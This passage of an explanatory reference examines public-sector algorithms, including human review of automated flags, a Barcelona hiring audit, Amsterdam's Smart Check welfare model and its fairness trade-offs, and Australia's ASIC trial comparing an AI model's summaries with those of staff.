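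This is good evidence against the idea that officials trust a prediction simply because a computer made it, but weaker evidence that human review works. A person who trusts an algorithm and an expert equally may still miss the mistakes of both, and participants in an experiment do not have a manager or a backlog of cases.

The time allowed for human review can make a large difference on its own. The invented benefits office at the start of this reference had 1,210 flagged claims to check. At half an hour each, one official would need 605 hours, or about four months of full-time work. If the office allows one month, the official has about eight minutes per claim, which may be too short even to get a reply from the claimant.

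Defenders of human review can answer that agencies could fix the causes of the known failures. In both the Dutch and the Australian scandals, officials lacked the information to spot the mistakes. Reviewers therefore need time, as well as information that the system did not have. They also need authority to drop a case or choose a milder response, which Dutch officials lacked under the strict reading of the repayment law.

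An agency can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by adding old cases with known outcomes to their normal work. If 50 of those cases are false positives and reviewers clear only five, the review is catching few of the software's errors. The share of recommendations that reviewers overrule is less useful, because a low share could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is looking closely.

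### What vendors tell public buyers

Officials often cannot get the information they need because their agency bought the system and does not know how it works. To help solve this problem, the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and governance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information) and interviewed 9 vendors and 10 public employees.

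Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Vendors gave no performance results on 21 forms, though on 18 of those they named a measure such as accuracy. Even a number could be hard to use, because a city cannot tell from a claim of 90% accuracy in internal testing what the test contained or whether its own residents' questions are similar.

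The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also worry about competitors and legal risk. Buyers want evidence for a purchasing decision, although some said they lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. One public employee described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. This benefit is plausible, but the researchers worked with the coalition's leadership and interviewed people already involved in this kind of work. A conversation also helps only if the agency can insist on an answer. The agency has the most power to do so before it signs the contract, when it can still refuse to buy a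 product that lacks test results.

The same gap limits public registers. An agency cannot publish how a bought-in algorithm works if the vendor has never told it.

### An audit of the whole process in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, runs an employment service that matches jobseekers with employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) presents an audit of that service by the firm Eticas. The audit used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

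An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to one analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and filters, which include age and sex, and searches a commercial platform called TalentClue. The analyst then chooses a shortlist for the employer from the profiles the platform returns. TalentClue does not disclose how it matches or ranks people, and the agency keeps no record of the search terms or the reasons for rejecting a candidate.

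The overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times that of men. Auditors call this figure the disparate impact ratio. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but EU and Spanish law have no such threshold.

The shortlists showed a different pattern:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
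|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in the worst-paid and part-time jobs, and worse in the others. In 15 of the 20 sectors, the agency also tended to match women with lower-paid vacancies than men. People aged 55 and over, about 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

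Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model alone would have passed the system. This slightly understates what model testing can do, because the audit's comparison is with a single overall ratio, and someone testing only the platform could also break its results down by salary and working hours. That tester would still see only how the platform responds to a given search. An analyst might search for "ten years of continuous experience", which excludes many women who took time off to raise children, and the platform could carry out that search perfectly. A platform test would also miss older people who never reach the database and employers who reject everyone over 50.

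The audit had no data on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so some of the differences it found may have legitimate causes. Many candidates probably appear in several records, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of people recorded as non-binary or other, against 11.89% of men, but the 3.51% figure is especially uncertain because it is based on 285 records and about ten shortlistings.

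A single audit can also go out of date quickly. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. The rest of the fall came from an improvement in women's relative chances, but the audit could not establish what caused it.

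It recommends that agencies monitor such figures continuously, record what analysts do and require vendors to provide enough information for an independent assessment. Barcelona Activa could start without the vendor's help by saving the search terms its analysts enter. An auditor could then rerun a search with one term removed and see who reappears.

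## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a risk-scoring model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The childcare benefits scandal was becoming public at the time, and the city wanted to show that it could build a fair model. It left out nationality and sex, tested the model for bias and consulted welfare recipients. But in a live pilot in 2023 the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding applications with problems, and appeared to treat some groups worse than others. The city stopped the project that November.

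Independent evaluations of public-sector systems are rare, as Galdón-Clavell notes, and Amsterdam was unusually open. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in early 2023 and received them immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the reporters saw no sign of altered figures, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

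### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam had used a model built with the consultancy Accenture for a similar purpose since 2017. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated people from the top 10%, about 1,000 a year on average.

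According to internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. About 21% of recipients had broken a rule, intentionally or not. If this means the model found 50% more rule-breakers than random selection would, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule and 68 had not.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city found bias through other internal tests and changed the model's inputs four times. It could not remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021, after using it for about four years.

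The reporters later ran their own tests, comparing the model's scores on two copies of the training data that differed in one respect, such as whether everyone was a man or a woman. Rotterdam's model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. It flagged an invented migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. The reporters could work out how many flags were mistaken in Amsterdam but not in Rotterdam, which would not release the outcomes of its investigations.

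### How Smart Check worked

An Amsterdam caseworker normally read each new welfare application and sent doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, while the applicants waited for money. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

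The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find problems more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the real aim, since people who are overpaid benefits have to repay the money.

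Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each feature (a piece of information about the applicant) and adds them up, so an official can see how much each one affected the score. Rotterdam's model, by contrast, combined 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, which nobody could realistically follow by hand. Smart Check had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city also tried to exclude proxies, features such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal someone's ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

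The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which it had labelled "investigation worthy" or not. More than half got the first label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The training cases were unusual because they included only people the city had already chosen to investigate. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so two officials might have labelled the same file differently.

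### Four measures of fairness

The city gave the reporters a confusion matrix for each group of applicants. For every 1,000 people in each group, the first version of the model produced roughly these results:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged by mistake | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly not flagged | 226 | 393 |

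There are several ways to judge from these numbers whether the model was fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them:

| Measure | What it shows | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Mistaken flags as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | Mistaken flags as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
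| False positive rate (FPR) | Mistaken flags as a share of people not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their files had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants whose files were also in order (the false positive rate). But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake (the false discovery rate). Each group could therefore correctly cite a measure on which the model treated it worse.

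The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share can hide unequal treatment of applicants who didn't need investigating, because it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those who did need investigating. In the first model's results, people who needed investigating made up about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would have passed the city's test. But it would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating and only 28% of the Dutch ones.

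Random selection would also have failed the test. Drawing 10% of each group at random would have wrongly selected 4.0% of the non-Dutch applicants and 5.3% of the Dutch ones, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications. This gap mostly disappears when few applications are wrong in either group, as in the ordinary caseload.

### Why the measures conflict

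The conflict between the false discovery rate and the false positive rate does not disappear so easily. Let *p* be the base rate in a group, and let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of applications worth investigating that the model catches. Correct flags then make up *p* × TPR of the group. For every correct flag there are FDR/(1 − FDR) mistaken ones, so mistaken flags make up *p* × TPR × FDR/(1 − FDR) of the group. Dividing this by 1 − *p*, the share of people not worth investigating, gives

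FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

For the non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44. For the Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26.

If the model had caught half of the applications worth investigating in each group, and 36% of its flags in each group had been mistaken, the false positive rate would still have been 42% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. This is because *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of applications worth investigating to the rest, is 1.67 times as large for the non-Dutch group. The city could have equalised the false positive rate as well, but only by catching a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, such as 30% instead of 50%. All three rates can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal too, unless the model makes no mistaken flags or no correct ones.

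A city with an imperfect model and unequal base rates has to choose which inequality to accept. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another, which is slightly too strong because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

It is also unclear whether the base rates were so different. They resemble those of the training cases, which came from people the city had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had sent Dutch applicants to enforcement on weaker grounds than they did foreigners, investigators would have found problems less often among the Dutch, even if both groups made mistakes equally often. The city's later test gives this explanation some support, because caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

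### How the city corrected the model

Before the live pilot, the city tested the first model in a form of shadow mode, running it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022 and having investigators re-examine the ones it flagged. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

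To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data, which means that it made some cases count for more than others. Suppose there were 100 training cases from each nationality group, and investigators had found problems in 50 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. The weights could be as follows:

| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
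| Western, problem | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
| Western, no problem | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Non-Western, problem | 60 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.13 | 45 |

Problems are now equally common in both groups. A feature that predicted problems only because it was more common among non-Western nationals is therefore no longer predictive, and the model is unlikely to use it.

The reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share, the city's chosen measure, between Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city did not notice because its bias tests did not account for whether applicants had children.

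### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. According to the platform, the model seemed to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because it is based on confusion matrices that the city itself calculated.

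The city had a better case for calling the bias analysis inconclusive. If half the applicants were women, a 22% gap between men and women would pass the usual statistical test for ruling out chance only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 315 of the 1,600 applicants, or one in five.

The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's entry in the national algorithm register, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes a procedure that explains most of the disagreement:

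1. The model labelled every application as worth investigating or not.
2. An enforcement official checked each flagged application and decided whether it really needed an investigation.
3. Income-support staff dealt with the other applications, and could still send one to enforcement if they had doubts.

People therefore handled every application, but only after the model had sorted them. If the city followed this procedure, no caseworker screened the same applications independently, so the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' performance on earlier applicants. The enforcement officials would also have known which applications the model had flagged, so their judgements would not have been blind.

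In the register entry, the city claims that the model is better than staff at assessing which applications to investigate. It wrote this before the pilot, and the claim was still there after an update in September 2025.

### Why the results changed

Flags increased because the cut-off of 0.56 suited the training cases, more than half of which were worth investigating, but not the ordinary caseload. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. If only 7% of live applications are worth investigating, the chance for an applicant with the same score is about 9%. To flag only people with at least an even chance of being worth investigating, the city would then have needed a cut-off of about 0.93.

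Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cut-off was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may account for some of the change, particularly in the bias between men and women. The city may also have overcorrected for nationality, because it chose weights that balanced the groups among people it had already investigated, and those weights may have been wrong for applicants in general. That would not directly explain the change for women, although the model's treatment of parents shows that correcting for one characteristic can affect another. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in 2021.

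The officials who checked the flags could have been another cause. In the pilot, the model made more mistakes on women and Dutch nationals, as caseworkers had before it. If investigators cleared people in those groups more readily, flags on them would count as mistakes more often, whether a model or a caseworker had made them. But when investigators rechecked the first model's flags, they found more mistakes among men and foreigners, so this can be at most part of the explanation.

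### Early objections and the decision to stop

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told reporters. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to end the experiment. It objected to treating features such as year of birth as signs of risk, and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. It also considered this use of applicants' data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

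The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. The elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot, and one councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city was informing the council instead of asking it.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been informally advising the city on its AI systems. He warned that correcting for nationality would not protect people who belonged to several groups at once. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and a model wrongly flags 5 Dutch men, 15 Dutch women, 15 migrant men and 5 migrant women. It makes 20 mistakes each for men, women, Dutch people and migrants, so it passes separate tests for bias by sex and by nationality.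 But it wrongly flags Dutch women three times as often as Dutch men. A city can also test these combinations, but each added characteristic makes the groups smaller and the results less certain.

De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to stop. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify that risk. The project team wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months. But its manager, Paul de Koning, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

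Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced later that month that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city council agreed with his decision on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, months after both decisions. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the city had achieved the projected savings, it would have recovered this money in about three months.

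### Did the trial succeed?

Amsterdam did much of what people had wanted the Dutch tax office and Australia's Department of Human Services to do. It tested the model before using it, compared it with its own staff, let outsiders examine it and stopped when the results were bad. The trial cost a little over half a million euros. De Koning said the city had wanted to find out whether the model worked rather than insist that it must, and on this view the trial succeeded.

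That is largely right, but the city could have learned most of this without putting real applicants at risk of a needless investigation. It could have run the reweighted model in shadow mode too, and had investigators assess a sample of flags from the model and from caseworkers without knowing which source each came from. This would also have compared the model directly with caseworkers, which the pilot did not do.

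The decision to stop also depended heavily on one politician. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped the project because the city could not meet the condition that it prevent unintended discrimination with certainty. No test can meet that condition, because there is always another group to examine and some chance of error. A stop rule that set a maximum gap between groups and a minimum number of cases would have been a fairer test for the project team and would have made it harder for a less cautious alderman to continue the project.

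### The case for banning risk profiling

De Zwart objects to more than the pilot's results. He questions whether a government may judge people by data about past behaviour when it cannot really predict what they will do. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a similar argument, drawing on 133 academic publications and human rights law. It calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, even if the system uses fixed rules instead of machine learning or a person makes the final decision.

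By risk profiling, Amnesty means selecting people because they statistically resemble past offenders, and not because of something they did that concretely points to fraud. It makes several connected claims:

- Governments have no reliable measure of fraud risk. They train models on records of past investigations, which often count honest mistakes as fraud and reflect earlier choices about whom to check.
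- The models find correlations without explaining what causes them, so nobody can tell when the predictions will stop working.
- Removing nationality or postcodes does not solve the problem, because poverty, housing and income are also unequally distributed between ethnic groups.
- The harm begins when an official treats someone as a suspect, so a later human review comes too late to prevent it.
- Profiling can reinforce itself, because the results of each round of checks may become training data for the next model.

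Profiling treats groups differently, so human rights law requires a strong justification for it. Amnesty finds too little evidence of benefits to justify it, and says that fairness measures at best spread the harm more evenly.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that works closely with the government, thinks agencies can use profiling responsibly under strict conditions. It wants them to show a clear and substantive link between each criterion and the risk, test that link statistically, and reject criteria that are strong proxies for characteristics such as ethnicity. It applied this approach to a profile that the Dutch student finance agency used to find abuse of grants for students living away from home. It found no statistical support for using age or type of education. Distance to the parents' home did predict abuse, but Algorithm Audit rejected this criterion because it was closely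 linked to migration background.

Amnesty replies that a random sample corrects only for the agency's choice of whom to check, not for inequalities in society that affect both people's behaviour and how officials record it. It also argues that checking one criterion at a time misses subtler combinations of criteria.

Amsterdam's experience supports Amnesty on several points. The training labels were subjective, the model picked up a bias by nationality without having nationality as a feature, and the correction failed in live use. The evidence that such models cannot predict at all is weaker. Amnesty describes Rotterdam's model as only marginally more accurate than random selection, but the internal figure was a 50% improvement. That is still poor when two-thirds of the people selected have done nothing wrong, and it may well be too little to justify the intrusion. But that judgement depends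 on the harms and benefits, and it could differ for a better model or a milder check.

Under a ban, the city would also need another way to decide whom to check. Amnesty suggests random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of being checked but finds few problems. If 7% of 1,600 applications, or 112, were worth investigating, 112 random checks would find about eight of them. Officials could presumably still act on concrete evidence in a file, such as a bank statement that contradicts the application.

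### Back to the caseworkers

When the pilot ended, caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's analysis had found bias in their work too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to a biased process was also a decision. The AI ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Van der Vliet said that her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

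Berkers and Chen are right that the city should judge a model against the process it would replace. Amsterdam could still reasonably drop Smart Check, since the model had shown no clear advantage over the caseworkers and would have cost more money to repair. But the city now knew about a problem with its staff and could measure it. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article from June 2025.

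Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a false positive might lead to an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

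## The Australian trial of AI summaries, 2024

In early 2024 Australia's securities regulator compared an AI model directly with staff at summarising submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Amsterdam's live pilot had made no such comparison with its caseworkers. Staff scored 81% and the model scored 47%, and the regulator decided not to use the tool. The trial covered only one early model, a handful of documents and a week of tuning, though people have often cited it as evidence that AI is bad at summarising.

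The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, financial markets and consumer credit. Its staff summarise submissions to inquiries related to its work, and a prominent inquiry can attract hundreds. ASIC said reading them all was becoming too onerous, according to RNZ (2024). It hired Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to run a proof of concept from 15 January to 16 February 2024. ASIC did not use the AI summaries in its regulatory work, so a bad one could do little harm.

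### How AWS ran the test

Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces most of the article in the news outlet Crikey that drew attention to AWS's report. Landymore, in *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees*, adds some details about the scoring. The test went roughly like this:

1. AWS tried several models and chose the most promising, Meta's Llama2-70B.
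2. The testers spent one week adjusting the model and its prompts, the written instructions it received.
3. The model summarised five submissions to an inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The prompts asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with context and page numbers.
4. Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority did the same task with similar instructions.
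5. Five ASIC assessors read the original submissions and scored the summaries, which carried only the labels A and B. The assessors did not know that AI had written any of them.

Llama2-70B was a respectable choice at the time. In August 2023, Willison (2023) relayed a claim by Anyscale that the model was about as factually accurate as OpenAI's GPT-4 for summaries and 30 times cheaper. Willison noted that Anyscale, which sold access to Llama 2, was not an unbiased source. By the time the trial ended, other developers had released several promising newer models.

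AWS found that summarising a document involved several tasks. The model had to find the references to ASIC, pick out the recommendations, answer specific questions and keep to a length. It did some of these well and others badly. AWS therefore split the work into separate steps, and found that specific prompts gave better results than generic ones. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) describes one prompt that asked for a summary of the mentions of ASIC with brief context, and told the model to answer concisely, in a human-like way, without repeating the question.

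Accounts differ on the number of documents. FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that Graham Jefferson, who leads digital transformation at ASIC, told a Senate hearing that the model and staff had each summarised around 50 submissions. Five is more likely for the final scoring, because the maximum score of 75 equals five criteria times five submissions times three points. The team may have used the others while tuning the prompts.

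### The scores

Wright gives the scores on three of the five criteria. Subtracting them from the totals leaves a combined score for the other two, length and references to more regulation.

| Criterion | Model | Staff | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Mentions of ASIC, with context | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Recommendations on regulating conflicts of interest | 5 | 8 | 15 |
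| Length and references to more regulation, combined | 15 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 35 (47%) | 61 (81%) | 75 |

The criterion on mentions of ASIC accounted for 10 of the 26 points by which staff outscored the model. AWS called finding references in a long document a "notoriously hard task" for this type of model. Without that criterion, the model would have scored 50% and staff 77%, a smaller but still large gap.

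The model came closest to staff on coherence, so its summaries were fairly readable and their main faults were in what they included and left out. Such faults can be harder for an office to catch, because readers tend to notice clumsy writing more easily than a missing paragraph.

The human baseline makes the scores much easier to interpret. For conflict-of-interest recommendations, the model got a third of the available points, but staff got only slightly more than half. Either the submissions were unclear on this subject or the assessors expected a lot. If AWS had scored only the model, readers would have compared its score with a perfect one, and it would have looked terrible.

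ASIC also benefited from using criteria that matched its needs, since a general test of summarising would not have measured how well a summary reported what a submission said about ASIC. But the total score weighted all five criteria equally, so a summary could miss every mention of ASIC and still score 80% by doing everything else perfectly. The score on that one criterion is more useful than the total to an office that mainly wants to know what people are saying about it.

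### What the assessors disliked

interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at* quotes many of the assessors' comments. One described a summary as "wordy and pointless", because it only repeated what was in the submission. Another would have found it difficult to use the model's output even as a starting point, and would have gone back to the original.

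Several of the assessors' comments were about what the summaries emphasised or left out. One summary opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not the focus of the submission or the inquiry. Another assessor expected to see a submission's 11 key points, but the summary did not give that level of detail. The model also missed much of one document's commentary on ASIC, including material under the heading "corporate regulator", which an ASIC employee would immediately know meant ASIC.

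Other summaries contained plain mistakes. In one case the human summary recorded that the submission did not refer to ASIC, while the model supplied analysis that was not in the document. The model also treated legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential, as a conflict-of-interest issue. In another summary it listed recommendations from an attachment as if they were the submission's own. The assessor noted that this "may cause misunderstanding".

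The model also could not provide page numbers when prompted for them. AWS thought that more work on the system could fix this. A model can cite a page correctly only if the text has been prepared to show where each page begins. The missing page numbers made the other mistakes more time-consuming, because anyone checking a doubtful statement had to search the whole submission for it.

ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, gave the Senate a milder account in May 2024. "It wasn't misleading, but it was bland," he said of the model's summary. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) points out that AWS's draft report contradicts him, since it records misleading information in some of the summaries. The difference affects how an office could use the tool, because readers can recognise a bland summary and go to the original, but they cannot tell from the summary alone that a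 recommendation has been attributed to the wrong document.

### How much five submissions can show

According to the Crikey article, staff beat the model on all five submissions. If staff and the model had been equally likely to win on each submission, staff would have won all five about once in 32 tries. The staff's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain.

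Suppose each submission was worth 15 points and staff led by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points on the five submissions. These invented leads add up to the real difference of 26 points. A standard 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true average lead, is

*d* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*,

where *d* is the average lead in the sample, *s* is its standard deviation (a measure of how much the leads vary), *n* is the number of submissions and *t* is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. Here *d* is 5.2, *s* is about 2.9 and *t* is 2.78, which gives a range from 1.6 to 8.8 points out of 15. The average lead on similar submissions could then be anywhere from about 11 to 58 percentage points, although the sample shows 35. With 50 submissions and the same amount of variation, the range would be about 29 to 40.

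Even 50 submissions from one inquiry would show only how well the model summarises submissions to that inquiry. Submissions about audit firms tend to come from organisations that write long, formal documents. An inquiry into bank closures might attract hundreds of short letters from customers, which could be easier or harder to summarise.

Scores on individual criteria are weaker evidence than the total. The model did worse than staff on every criterion, but it trailed by only two points on coherence, where one extra point on each of two submissions would have made the result a tie.

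The trial had only five assessors, which adds more uncertainty because one person's taste can noticeably change the result. A strict assessor has little effect on the comparison if they mark both summaries equally strictly. But one who dislikes repetition will mark down a repetitive model every time, while another might care more about completeness.

The blind scoring was also imperfect. When the team revealed that the test involved AI, three of the five assessors said they had suspected it. Some may have thought so only in hindsight, but a wordy style could have revealed which summaries were the model's, and a suspicious assessor might have looked harder for mistakes in them. Such bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each assessor controlled a fifth of the points and only those three were biased, each would have had to favour staff by almost nine points out of 15 to produce it.

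AWS had commercial interests, since it sells AI services and its Titan model competed with Llama 2. But ASIC's employees gave the scores, and a poor result would not obviously help AWS sell AI to a regulator.

### Would the summaries have saved time?

After reading the summaries, the assessors generally agreed that the model's output could create more work in its current state, because staff would need to check the facts or because the original presented the information better. AWS measured the quality of the summaries but not how long staff would take to check and correct them.

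Whether AI summaries save time depends on whether anyone still reads the original. Suppose an official needs 60 minutes to read a submission and 30 to summarise it. With an AI draft, the official still reads the submission, then spends 20 minutes checking the draft against it and 15 correcting mistakes. The job now takes 95 minutes instead of 90. If a better model cuts the checking to 10 minutes and the corrections to 5, the job takes 75 minutes. The saving is useful but modest, because reading still takes an hour.

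An office can save far more time by using summaries to decide which submissions to read. At 90 minutes each, 100 submissions take 150 hours. If officials spend five minutes on each AI summary and then read only the 30 submissions that seem relevant, they need about 53 hours. But they will skip a relevant submission if the model misses what it says about ASIC. Llama2-70B scored 5 out of 15 for finding what submissions said about ASIC, so it was least suited to choosing which ones to read.

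ASIC could have tested both uses with little extra work. Its staff were already writing summaries, so it could have timed them and compared the results with the times of other staff working from the model's drafts. To test the second use, it could have asked officials to choose the relevant submissions from the AI summaries alone and counted how many they missed.

Jefferson called the experiment a success but told the Senate that the results were not good enough for ASIC to use that technique. That is reasonable, since a proof of concept succeeds if it shows whether a technique works. ASIC kept testing other tools, and by then about 150 of its staff were trying Microsoft's Copilot in a government-wide trial.

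### "Worse than humans in every way"

Crikey ran a headline saying that AI was worse than humans "in every way" at summarising information, and other outlets repeated the claim. Many people will have seen only the headline. The article itself was more careful, naming the model, mentioning that newer ones had already overtaken it and including AWS's view that better prompts could improve the results.

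ASIC had already warned against this reading in its submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the uptake of AI technologies in Australia* (2024). It described the scores as "point-in-time results" for certain prompts, one model and one use, and wrote that they should not be extrapolated more widely. AWS made a similar point in the report, predicting that future models were "highly likely" to do better (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task*).

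The trial was useful even though the model it tested is now old. In February 2024 an agency might have adopted Llama2-70B, and the results gave ASIC a good reason not to. An agency choosing a tool in December 2026 faces a different decision, because the models it can buy are several generations newer and far more capable.

According to Information Age, ASIC told the Senate committee that the findings supported using generative AI to help people with their work, but not to do it for them. That may be good policy, but the trial provides little evidence for it, because it compared summaries generated by a model with summaries people wrote without the model's help. Emmanuelle Walkowiak, an economist at RMIT University, told Information Age that the trial had not assessed how AI could help staff with their tasks. If checking the model's drafts did take longer than starting from scratch, the model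 would have failed as an assistant as well as a replacement.

### Later tests and what a repeat would need

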